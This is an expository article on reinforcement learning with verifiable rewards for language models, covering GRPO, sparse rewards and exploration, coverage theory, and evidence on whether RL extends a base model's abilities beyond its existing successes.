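# Sparse Rewards and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models, and Hybrid Methods That Add Outside Solutions

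## How language models are trained with supervised examples and with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own attempts at problems. The model writes a solution, a program marks it right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes text like the correct solutions more likely and text like the incorrect ones less likely. The method suits mathematics and programming best because a program can compare a final answer with the known one or run code against tests. RLVR became prominent in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) credit DeepSeek-R1 with showing that RLVR can draw sophisticated reasoning out of a base model (one that has only been pretrained on general text) without any worked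 solutions to copy.

Reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards works only if the model sometimes succeeds. On problems far beyond the model's ability, it succeeds so rarely that the reward is *sparse*, and progress then depends on *exploration*, the variety of attempts the model produces. Several research groups have tried to address this by using outside solutions, usually written by a stronger model, during RL itself. These hybrid methods combine supervised training and RL, which change a model in quite different ways.

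### The model as a policy

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary; a sampler draws one, appends it, and the process repeats. In reinforcement learning a model seen this way is a *policy*, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, spell out the correspondence: the state is the question plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the attempt ends when the model emits an end marker or exhausts its token budget. One complete attempt is a *rollout*. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

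$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $|y|$ is the length of the answer. The product shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. A model that gives each token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.99 has roughly a 1 in 23,000 chance of writing that exact solution. Many different texts reach the same correct answer, so the chance of solving the problem can be far higher. Still, a policy may never sample a particular line of reasoning, even if it gives that reasoning a nonzero probability.

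### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to predict, token by token, a solution that someone or something else wrote. The quantity it minimizes is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so surprising tokens dominate. Tokens in the question do not count towards the loss. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in a batch of several solutions, the standard loss averages over all the response tokens together. Some widely used training software computed this average incorrectly, which affected comparisons between methods.

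During SFT, the model predicts each token of a reference solution from the tokens before it, without generating any solutions itself. The loss gives equal weight to decisive steps and pointless detours, so whoever chooses the solutions must judge their quality beforehand.

### Verifiable rewards

RLVR replaces the reference solution with a score. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models after pretraining. In the existing procedure for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second neural network trained on people's preferences scores each response. *Tulu 3* replaced that network with a verification function, as earlier work had already done for mathematics alone. In the mathematical version that most hybrid papers use, the reward $R$ is 1 if the rollout contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*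 (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the hybrid method LUFFY, uses a checker called Math-Verify to compare the final answer with the known one, and gives no credit for format or length. A rollout can therefore earn the full reward despite faulty reasoning, or earn nothing because of an arithmetic slip at the end of a nearly perfect solution.

The aim is to maximize the average reward over rollouts that the policy itself samples. Calculus turns this aim into a usable update:

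$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left( R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right)$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the text $y$ more likely, and SFT follows the same direction. The formula therefore amounts to supervised training on the model's own rollouts, each weighted by its reward. If the rewards are only 0 and 1, the update makes successful rollouts more likely and ignores failed ones. Practical algorithms subtract a baseline from the reward, typically the average, so that the update also makes below-average rollouts less likely. Subtracting the baseline makes the estimate less noisy. It leaves the expected update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the token being scored, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens always sum to one and the extra terms cancel. The reward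 minus its baseline is the *advantage*.

### One step of GRPO

The standard algorithm in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), usually estimates the baseline with a separately trained network, which takes a lot of memory and compute for a large model. GRPO gets the baseline from other attempts at the same problem.

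A step begins with a group of $G$ rollouts for one problem, sampled from the policy as it stands, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The DeepSeekMath experiments used 64 rollouts per problem; the hybrid papers mostly use eight. The checker scores each one, and the algorithm computes the advantage of rollout $i$ from the group's rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

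Every token in the rollout receives this same number, since a single mark at the end cannot say which step deserved it.

In a group of eight rollouts with one success, the mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875}$, about 0.33. The successful rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.33, about +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets about −0.38, so the eight advantages sum to zero. With four successes out of eight, each success would get +1 and each failure −1. Training therefore reinforces a rare success strongly and discourages each common failure only weakly, which is desirable for learning hard problems, provided the rare success occurs.

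Liu and colleagues object to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to problems that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed, where rewards vary least. In the group of eight, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 5.3 with one success and 8 with four. Without the division, the totals are 1.75 and 4, so the one-success total falls from about two-thirds of the four-success total to less than half. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, uses $R_i - \text{mean}$ alone, which makes the advantages in the one-success case +0.875 and −0.125. It also stops dividing each rollout's contribution by its length, because that division penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones and so encourages rambling. In their experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Dr. GRPO made incorrect answers substantially shorter.

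The effect on accuracy is less clear. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a small test on grade-school arithmetic with a one-billion-parameter model, where two Dr. GRPO runs reached 52.9% and 54.4%, compared with 52.6% for ordinary GRPO. The two Dr. GRPO runs differed by 1.5 points, more than their average lead of about 1 point over GRPO, and every variant was still improving after 80 steps. The choice matters here mainly for reading formulas, because Yan and colleagues print the advantage with the division but remove it in all their experiments.

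What remains is the update. Training software often makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, and after the first of these the policy is no longer quite the one that produced the text. The *importance ratio* corrects for the difference, token by token:

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

It starts at 1 and moves away as the policy changes. GRPO takes over from PPO a rule called clipping, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed to stop any one batch from moving the policy too far. For each token the algorithm maximizes

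$$\min\left( \rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i \right)$$

where the clip function cuts the ratio off at the two limits and $\epsilon$ is commonly 0.2. If the advantage is positive, the token stops contributing once its probability has risen by more than 20%. If the advantage is negative, it stops contributing once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. In Schulman and colleagues' tests on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best run scores 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the same algorithm without any restraint averaged −0.39.

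The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio further but puts no hard limit on it. Because the clipping limits are proportional, they allow rare tokens the smallest absolute increases. A token at probability 0.10 can rise to 0.12 before clipping takes effect, while one at 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012.

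The original GRPO also penalizes the policy for drifting away from a reference model. Liu and colleagues argue that this penalty guards against the policy exploiting a learned reward model, a risk that a rule-based checker mostly removes. They leave the penalty out, as do Yan and colleagues.

### Measuring success and variety

Two quantities recur in the arguments over what this training achieves. The first, *pass@k*, is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts at a problem is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way of estimating it: sample $n$ attempts, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

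$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. One of the problems they print had a success rate of 0.005 per attempt. At that rate a hundred attempts include a correct one about 39% of the time, so pass@1 can make a problem look hopeless when the model does, occasionally, solve it.

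*Entropy* measures how spread out the policy's next-token choices are. At a given position, it is $-\sum_v \pi_\theta(v) \log \pi_\theta(v)$, summed over the vocabulary. This is 0 when one token is certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. Papers report the average over positions. RL tends to lower entropy because it keeps reinforcing what already works. In Yan and colleagues' run of plain RL, entropy fell to nearly zero after about 200 steps, at which point eight rollouts for the same problem are nearly identical. Some training recipes add a small entropy bonus to slow this decline.

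### What each kind of training can teach

Text sampled from the current policy is *on-policy* data, and text from anywhere else is *off-policy*. In practice, the policy may change slightly between generating a rollout and training on it, but researchers still count GRPO as on-policy. A solution written by another model is much further off-policy, because the policy being trained might never have produced it.

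DeepSeekMath compared two ways of fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions. One run sampled the solutions from the frozen starting model, and the other sampled them from the current model as it trained. The two runs performed about equally early on, but the run with fresh samples performed clearly better later.

The drawback of on-policy data is that the policy has to find the good text itself. SFT can raise the probability of any training text, including reasoning that the model would not produce in a million attempts, but it also copies any mistakes in that text. RL can only reweight what the policy samples. Liu and colleagues write that if the base policy cannot produce a single rollout with the correct answer, RL cannot improve it, because there is no reward signal. In GRPO, a group in which every attempt fails provides no learning signal.

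This limit is somewhat flexible, because each update changes what the policy will sample next and because practice on one set of problems can carry over to others. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model only on grade-school questions and nearly doubled its accuracy on much harder tests. They interpret this as RL reinforcing sound reasoning habits the model already had, without adding new knowledge. Developers commonly run SFT first and RL afterwards to try to get the benefits of both.

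### The shared test setting

Most of the hybrid methods have been tested in the same setting, so their results are unusually easy to compare. They train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model that Alibaba pretrained with an emphasis on mathematics. The training problems come from OpenR1-Math-220k, a public collection of problems with *reasoning traces* (full written chains of reasoning ending in an answer) by DeepSeek-R1, which acts as the *teacher*. Yan and colleagues started from 94,000 problems and discarded traces that were longer than 8,192 tokens or reached a wrong answer, which left about 46,000 problems, each with a verified solution. Limozin and colleagues list five hybrid methods that train on this set: LUFFY, ReLIFT, SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT. All five use eight rollouts per problem and 500 training steps. Two others, SuperRL and SASR, use different set-ups, so their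 results are not directly comparable with these five.

The tests are six sets of mathematics problems. Yan and colleagues measured the untrained model on all of them:

| Test | Content | Scoring | Base model, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | US invitational competition | average of 32 attempts | 11.5 |
| AIME 2025 | the following year's competition | average of 32 attempts | 4.9 |
| AMC | US competition, easier than AIME | average of 32 attempts | 31.3 |
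| MATH-500 | high-school competition problems | one attempt | 43.6 |
| Minerva | quantitative science and mathematics | one attempt | 7.4 |
| OlympiadBench | olympiad-level problems | one attempt | 15.6 |

For small test sets, the average of 32 attempts (written avg@32) gives a steadier estimate of pass@1 than a single attempt. It differs from pass@32, which would be much higher. Many of the papers also include three non-mathematical tests (ARC-Challenge, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro) to check whether the training harms performance in other areas.

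Gains over the base scores in the table are a poor measure of how much a method has taught the model. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with several prompt formats. It scored 0% with the prompt template from DeepSeek-R1's training, 50.6% with Qwen's own template and 69.0% with the bare question. They suspect that its pretraining data included questions joined to their answers. Most of a gain from a base score of 43.6% can come from the model recovering skills that an unsuitable prompt had suppressed. Comparisons between two trained models are more reliable than comparisons with the base model.

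Some papers repeat their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model from Meta with much less mathematics in its pretraining than Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the methods behave quite differently on it. Both are small open models, far behind the best models of late 2026. DeepSeek built its own RL-trained reasoner from a base model with 685 billion parameters, nearly a hundred times as many as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A problem that the small model fails in all eight attempts may be easy for a larger one.

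## Why a problem the model never solves yields no learning signal

When all eight rollouts for a problem fail, every reward is 0, and so is the group's mean reward. The numerator of each advantage, the reward minus the mean, is therefore 0. The standard deviation in the denominator is also 0, and training software adds a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. *Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses one millionth. Each advantage is then 0, and because the advantage multiplies every token's contribution to the update, this *zero-reward group* contributes nothing. *When All Rollouts Fail* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this a learning cliff.

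*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three algorithms besides GRPO under which a problem with no correct rollout contributes no gradient, including REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. Scoring failures as −1 instead of 0 does not help GRPO, because the group mean becomes −1 too. *BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) mixes past rewards on similar problems into the baseline, which can give the failures in a zero-reward group a negative advantage. That update makes the sampled wrong answers less likely, but it provides almost no information about which other answer is right.

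Nor is this only bad luck in sampling. If $p$ is the probability that one rollout is correct, the policy-gradient formula with rewards of 0 and 1 becomes

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p \cdot \mathbb{E}\left( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\middle|\; y \text{ is correct} \right)$$

The average update towards correct solutions has the success probability $p$ as a factor, so it is tiny for a very hard problem even with unlimited rollouts. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which enlarges the update when a rollout succeeds but has no effect when every rollout fails.

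The model still changes when one group earns zero reward, because the other problems in the batch update the same parameters. If every problem in the batch is too hard, the parameters stay the same. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL for language models, reports such a run, in which the reward was exactly 0.000 for 156 steps on a task far beyond the base model.

### Filters that drop the problem

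Groups without a signal take up room in the batch and make the remaining gradient noisier. The open-source training system *DAPO* (2025) introduced *dynamic sampling*, which keeps drawing problems until the batch is filled with groups that contain both successes and failures. The paper's stated reason is that the number of problems the model always solves grows during training, but the filter also removes problems the model never solves. Training with the filter reached the same performance in fewer steps. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) recommends a similar filter for large runs.

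Dropping a group whose gradient is zero loses nothing from that step, but it can direct later computing away from the hardest problems. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that, with the same small group size for every problem, the hardest ones will nearly always fail the filter, so training concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. Li and colleagues add that much of the useful learning comes from turning failures into successes. Problems that dynamic sampling drops can still come up on the next pass through the data, whereas deleting never-solved problems before training removes them permanently.

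*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) makes a subtler objection, that dynamic sampling skews updates on hard problems towards avoiding wrong answers. Nearly every correct rollout on a hard problem is in a mixed group, so the filter barely changes the average advantage of correct rollouts. Most failed rollouts, however, are in zero-reward groups, which the filter discards. With a success rate of $p = 0.01$ and groups of eight, only about 7% of failed rollouts share a group with a success, and discarding the rest raises the average penalty on a failure roughly fifteenfold. This is correct for the averages, but the advantages in each surviving group still sum to zero, as they did before filtering, so it is not obvious that the filter changes the balance of any actual update.

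### How many attempts a success takes

If the attempts are independent, the chance that all $k$ of them fail is $(1-p)^k$, and the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

which is pass@k for that problem. Strictly, a GRPO group also needs at least one failure, so Li and colleagues subtract a further $p^k$, a negligible amount when the problem is hard. The average number of attempts up to the first success is $1/p$.

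| Success rate $p$ | Chance of a success in 8 rollouts | Chance in 64 rollouts | Average rollouts per success | Rollouts for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% | 10 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47% | 100 | about 230 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% | 1,000 | about 2,300 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0008% | 0.006% | 1,000,000 | about 2.3 million |

Larger groups help with the problems in the second row but hardly help with those in the last. Li and colleagues tested this calculation by sampling 256 answers to each of 1,000 problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Eight rollouts were typically enough only when the success rate was between 0.1 and 0.9, and even 32 were too few near the extremes.

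Repeated passes through the data give each problem more attempts, but these accumulate slowly. One of Li and colleagues' training runs took about 70 steps per pass and lasted around 1,000 steps, which gives each problem about 114 rollouts. A problem whose success rate stayed at 0.001 would have about an 11% chance of being solved even once. At a success rate of one in a million, it would take nearly nine thousand times as many rollouts to average one success.

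### Where such small probabilities come from

A fairly short chain of decisions can reduce a model's success rate to one in a million. Suppose a solution requires twenty independent choices, such as which lemma to use or which variable to eliminate, and the model makes each one correctly half the time. The chance of getting all twenty right is $0.5^{20}$, or about one in 1,050,000. This chance rises steeply with the accuracy of each choice, to about 1.2% at 80% accuracy and about 12% at 90%.

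Real solutions can succeed more often than this, because a model may notice a mistake and go back, or there may be several correct routes. Dependence between steps can also lower the success rate. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) joined grade-school arithmetic questions into chains, with each answer feeding into the next question, and tested a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. The model answered 82.8% of single questions correctly but only 3.6% of five-question chains, whereas independent errors would have given 39%. They conclude that long chains need skills that single questions do not exercise, such as keeping track of intermediate values.

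They also tried training on the five-question chains alone, rewarding only the final answer. Accuracy on those chains ended at 1.5%, below where it started. In their simplified mathematical model, the signal-to-noise ratio of an update is proportional to the number of rollouts times the probability $s$ of getting the whole chain right. To keep the signal usable, the batch has to grow as $1/s$, which is exponential in the length of the chain. Even a noise-free step improves the policy by an amount that shrinks with $s^2$. Training on short chains first avoids the exponential growth in this model, assuming the skills for each length carry over to the next.

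### One mark for a whole answer

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ different texts of 1,000 tokens. SFT on a reference solution of that length provides a target for every token, while RLVR provides one pass-or-fail reward at the end. That reward carries at most one bit of information. When the model's success rate is $p = 0.001$, it carries about 0.011 bits on average, because nearly every attempt fails, as expected.

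In the example with twenty choices, a rollout that goes wrong only on the last choice gets the same reward of 0 as one that goes wrong at the start. GRPO computes a single advantage for each rollout, so, as *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) notes, it gives no direct credit to intermediate steps. Even when one rollout in a group succeeds, the update discourages every token of the failed rollouts, including their sound steps, and encourages any detours in the successful one. These errors tend to average out over many groups because good steps appear more often in correct rollouts, but this can happen only if some rollouts succeed.

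A pretrained model gives almost no probability to gibberish, so its search is already confined to a small part of the space of possible texts. Its success therefore depends less on the size of that space than on how much probability it gives to good answers, which theorists call *coverage*.

### Coverage and the cost of search

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, work out how coverage limits RL. Their starting point is a base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and an objective that combines the reward with a penalty for moving away from that model:

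$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left( r^*(x,y) \right) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward, $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximizes this objective is $\pi^*_\beta$. The coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which it raises the probability of any response:

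$$C_{\text{cov}}(\pi^*_\beta) = \sup_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

A large coefficient therefore means *poor* coverage. The coefficient is roughly the number of responses one must sample from the base model to get a high reward by chance.

Foster and colleagues prove that the number of samples an algorithm must draw from the model, $T_{\text{comp}}$, is in the worst case at least of the order of

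$$\min\left\{ C_{\text{cov}}(\pi^*_\beta),\; \exp(R_{\max}/\beta) \right\}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the maximum reward. The second term reflects the penalty, which keeps the optimal policy from raising any response's probability by more than that factor.

Suppose a problem has one correct response, with reward 1, and the base model gives that response a probability of one in a million. The optimal policy multiplies this probability by $\exp(1/\beta)$ and then rescales all probabilities to sum to one. With $\beta = 0.05$, the multiplier is about 485 million, the optimal policy solves the problem 99.8% of the time, and $C_{\text{cov}}$ is close to a million, in line with the arithmetic above. With a stronger penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is only about 22,000, and $C_{\text{cov}}$ falls to roughly 21,600. Less search is needed because the optimal policy now solves the problem only 2%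 of the time.

The proof uses a problem with one high-reward response hidden among many others. The algorithm can find this response in two ways. It can sample from the base model until the response appears, which takes about $C_{\text{cov}}$ draws, or it can search for a setting of the model's parameters that makes the response likely, which takes an amount of work that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

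The result rests on several assumptions:

- The algorithm can learn about responses only by sampling them, either from the base model or from a policy with parameters it chooses. Foster and colleagues call this the sampling-oracle framework.
- The policies are *linear softmax* policies. Each multiplies the base model's probabilities by $\exp(\langle \theta, \phi(x,y) \rangle / \beta)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of numerical features of the response and training adjusts only the weights $\theta$. This resembles training the last layer of a network and freezing the rest.
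- The objective includes the KL penalty, which Yan and colleagues, for example, leave out.
- There are enough features, and the algorithm does not simply check a large share of all possible responses.

The full theorem also has an exponential term, $\exp(1/(2\beta))$ for rewards of at most 1, which can bring the bound well below $C_{\text{cov}}$. The bound is best read as a worst case for an idealized model. It formalizes why search by sampling takes many samples, but it does not predict how many a particular GRPO run will need. It also does not apply to an algorithm that receives the hidden response from an outside teacher, because that algorithm does not need to sample it.

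### Why coverage limits computation and not data

Foster and colleagues count the samples an algorithm draws from the model separately from the rewards it uses. Only the number of samples has to grow with $C_{\text{cov}}$. In their setting, differences in reward are a linear function of the features, so the reward for one response is evidence about every response with similar features. With $d$ features, the learner has $d$ weights to estimate, and a modest number of well-chosen responses is enough to estimate them, even if all of those responses score badly. An earlier algorithm, XPO, needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ rewards to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, regardless of coverage.

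Most of the computation goes into finding those informative responses. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many responses from the base model and obtains a reward only for those whose features differ enough from the features of responses it has already collected. It therefore needs few rewards, but the number of samples grows polynomially with $C_{\text{cov}}$. They also show, under a standard conjecture about computational hardness, that changing the training loss to favor exploration cannot achieve both kinds of efficiency if the algorithm still explores with ordinary linear softmax policies.

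The distinction matters most when feedback is expensive, as with human graders. In RLVR on mathematics, checking an answer takes almost no compute and generating it takes a lot, so scoring fewer answers helps little. GRPO doesn't score fewer answers anyway, since it scores every rollout it samples.

Foster and colleagues' final result concerns *multi-turn* exploration, in which the algorithm can start generating from any partial response. The relevant quantity is then a token-level coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises the probability of any single next token given the text so far. This coefficient can be at most 2 even when the coefficient for whole responses is at least $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps. In the example of twenty choices, raising the probability of each correct choice from one-half to one doubles it at every step, but multiplies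 the probability of the whole correct sequence by about a million. An algorithm that can return to a partial response with nineteen correct choices has an even chance of completing it correctly.

Their algorithm works backwards from the last step and needs a number of samples polynomial in the token-level coefficient, even though only complete responses receive rewards. It assumes that a token-by-token policy of the same linear form can represent the optimal policy. They present the result as a proof of concept because the polynomial is much worse than SpannerSampling's. Methods that start rollouts from part of a known solution have a related advantage.

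### Later theory on end-of-answer rewards

Rewards given only at the end of an answer sometimes require exponentially more data than rewards at each step, but not always. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm for end-only rewards whose data requirement grows only with the cube of the number of steps. This holds if the environment is *coverable*, meaning that some fixed distribution of data represents reasonably well whatever any candidate policy might do. They also construct a two-step problem where end-only rewards require a number of samples exponential in $d$, the dimension of the reward function, while rewards at each step require about $d^2$, so length is not the only source of difficulty. Their results concern the amount of data, and they do not claim that the general algorithm is computationally practical.

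Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, come closer to the language-model case by studying a token-by-token model with fixed features, in which each question has exactly one correct sequence of $N$ tokens. If the base model gives that sequence a probability $\alpha$, a form of policy gradient can make it nearly certain with a number of reward checks roughly proportional to $1/\alpha$. If the base model does no better than random guessing among $k$ tokens at each position, $1/\alpha$ is $k^N$. They prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm relying on end-of-answer rewards can avoid this scaling.

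Here even the number of rewards grows exponentially. This is consistent with Foster and colleagues' result because a failure is less informative here than in their setting. With their linear rewards, a poor response is evidence about similar responses, whereas an exact-match reward of 0 rules out one sequence and little else. A verifiable reward on a hard mathematics problem is closer to the exact-match case, although many different texts can earn it.

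A checker that could determine after each token whether the answer was still correct would replace $k^N$ with roughly $Nk$ in Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's worst case. For twenty choices between two options, that is 40 instead of about a million, ignoring the bound's other factors. But the checker has to be accurate. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) considers samplers that can extend any partial answer and use a reward model to score it. In the worst case, the computation required still grows exponentially with length unless the scores are nearly consistent from one step to the next. A program that compares final answers provides no scores for partial answers.

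### How common zero-reward groups are

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with four billion parameters, on DAPO-MATH-17K, a widely used set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. With 32 attempts per problem and up to 16,000 tokens per attempt, the model produced a correct rollout for fewer than half of the problems. On the rest, a standard GRPO group would usually yield no learning signal.

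The model can probably solve some of those problems occasionally. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, it will still fail 32 times in a row about 19% of the time. Qu and colleagues also warn that a token limit can cut off attempts that would have succeeded, and that training on problems affected by this limit is often easy because the model learns to write shorter solutions. When they chose hard problems for their own experiments, they allowed 32,000 tokens and up to 128 attempts.

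The share of zero-reward groups also changes during training. Li and colleagues tracked it for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems, with eight rollouts each. It peaked near 95% during the first pass through the data and was around 20% late in the run. Formatting may account for part of the early peak, since this model's scores depend strongly on the prompt, but it less easily explains the late figure. By then, the share of groups in which every rollout succeeded had risen to about 40%, and by step 1,000 only about a fifth of the rollouts were contributing to the gradient.

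Model size also affects how often a group gives no learning signal. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) reports that, over the first 200 steps, just over three-fifths of the batch for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell in zero-reward groups. For larger Qwen3 models, between 44% and 49% of groups mixed successes and failures, and the groups that gave no signal were more often all successes.

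A zero-reward group can also come from a faulty problem. *P1-VL* (2026), which trains models on physics olympiad problems, treats those with no success in 72 attempts as either very hard or badly posed. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) found that 20.7% of GRPO groups on a set of software-repair tasks received no reward, and that 68.8% of those groups belonged to tasks whose tests wrongly rejected valid solutions. When the researchers disabled the faulty checks and reran the tests, 19.5% of the zero-reward attempts on the flawed tasks passed. In those cases the model had solved the problem, so a better test would have restored the signal without any change to the training algorithm.

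## What reinforcement learning adds to the base model

If problems the model never solves contribute nothing to training, RLVR may only make existing successes more frequent. A model that solves a problem once in fifty attempts would learn to solve it nearly every time, but it would not learn to solve problems beyond its reach. Some researchers think this is roughly what happens. Others think that long training on varied problems teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before. This disagreement matters for hybrid methods because, if RLVR only amplifies the model's own successes, new ones must come from another source.

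Both sides accept that RLVR raises pass@1. They disagree about pass@k when k is in the hundreds or thousands.

### Curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case against the view that RL gives models new abilities, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with versions that other groups had trained by RL, mostly with GRPO. Each base model and its RL-trained version received the same prompt and could generate up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. Attempts per problem ranged from 128 on the larger test sets to 1,024 on AIME 2024.

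The RL-trained models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. The results were similar for programming problems and for mathematics with images.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

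| GRPO steps | pass@1, training problems, % | pass@256, training problems, % | pass@1, new problems, % | pass@256, new problems, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

At 128 problems per step, 450 steps of training make about 29 passes over the same 2,000 problems. After step 150, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones. Overfitting to a small problem set may therefore explain some of the lost coverage, and a larger set might have preserved more coverage.

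The detailed results are also less uniform than the headline finding, because the base model does not always score higher. On MATH-500, all six RL algorithms tested scored slightly above the base model at k = 256, with 96.4% to 97.4% against 96.2%. One of them, Reinforce++, was also about half a point ahead on both the training problems and the new ones. None of these leads is large enough to suggest much new ability.

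The same pattern appears in newer models. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. The RL model scored 9.5 points higher than the base model with one attempt per problem and 4.6 points higher with 128 attempts. With 256 attempts, the two were nearly equal, at 61.4% for the RL model and 61.6% for the base model.

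### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would get about 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 tries, so a high pass@k on this test does not by itself show that a model can solve the problems by reasoning.

Yue and colleagues checked for guessing in two ways. First, they removed AIME 2024 problems that the model could occasionally answer without writing out reasoning. This left 18 of the 30 problems, and the curves looked much the same. Second, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those with a success rate below 5%. On grade-school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On the filtered AIME set, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out an ambiguous case, and the RL model for 4 of 6. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the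 programming results, because an answer has to pass every test.

The AIME sample is tiny, but together these checks make it hard to attribute the whole effect to luck. The lists of solved problems are consistent with the checks. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 problems, including all 19 that the RL model solved. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the RL model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

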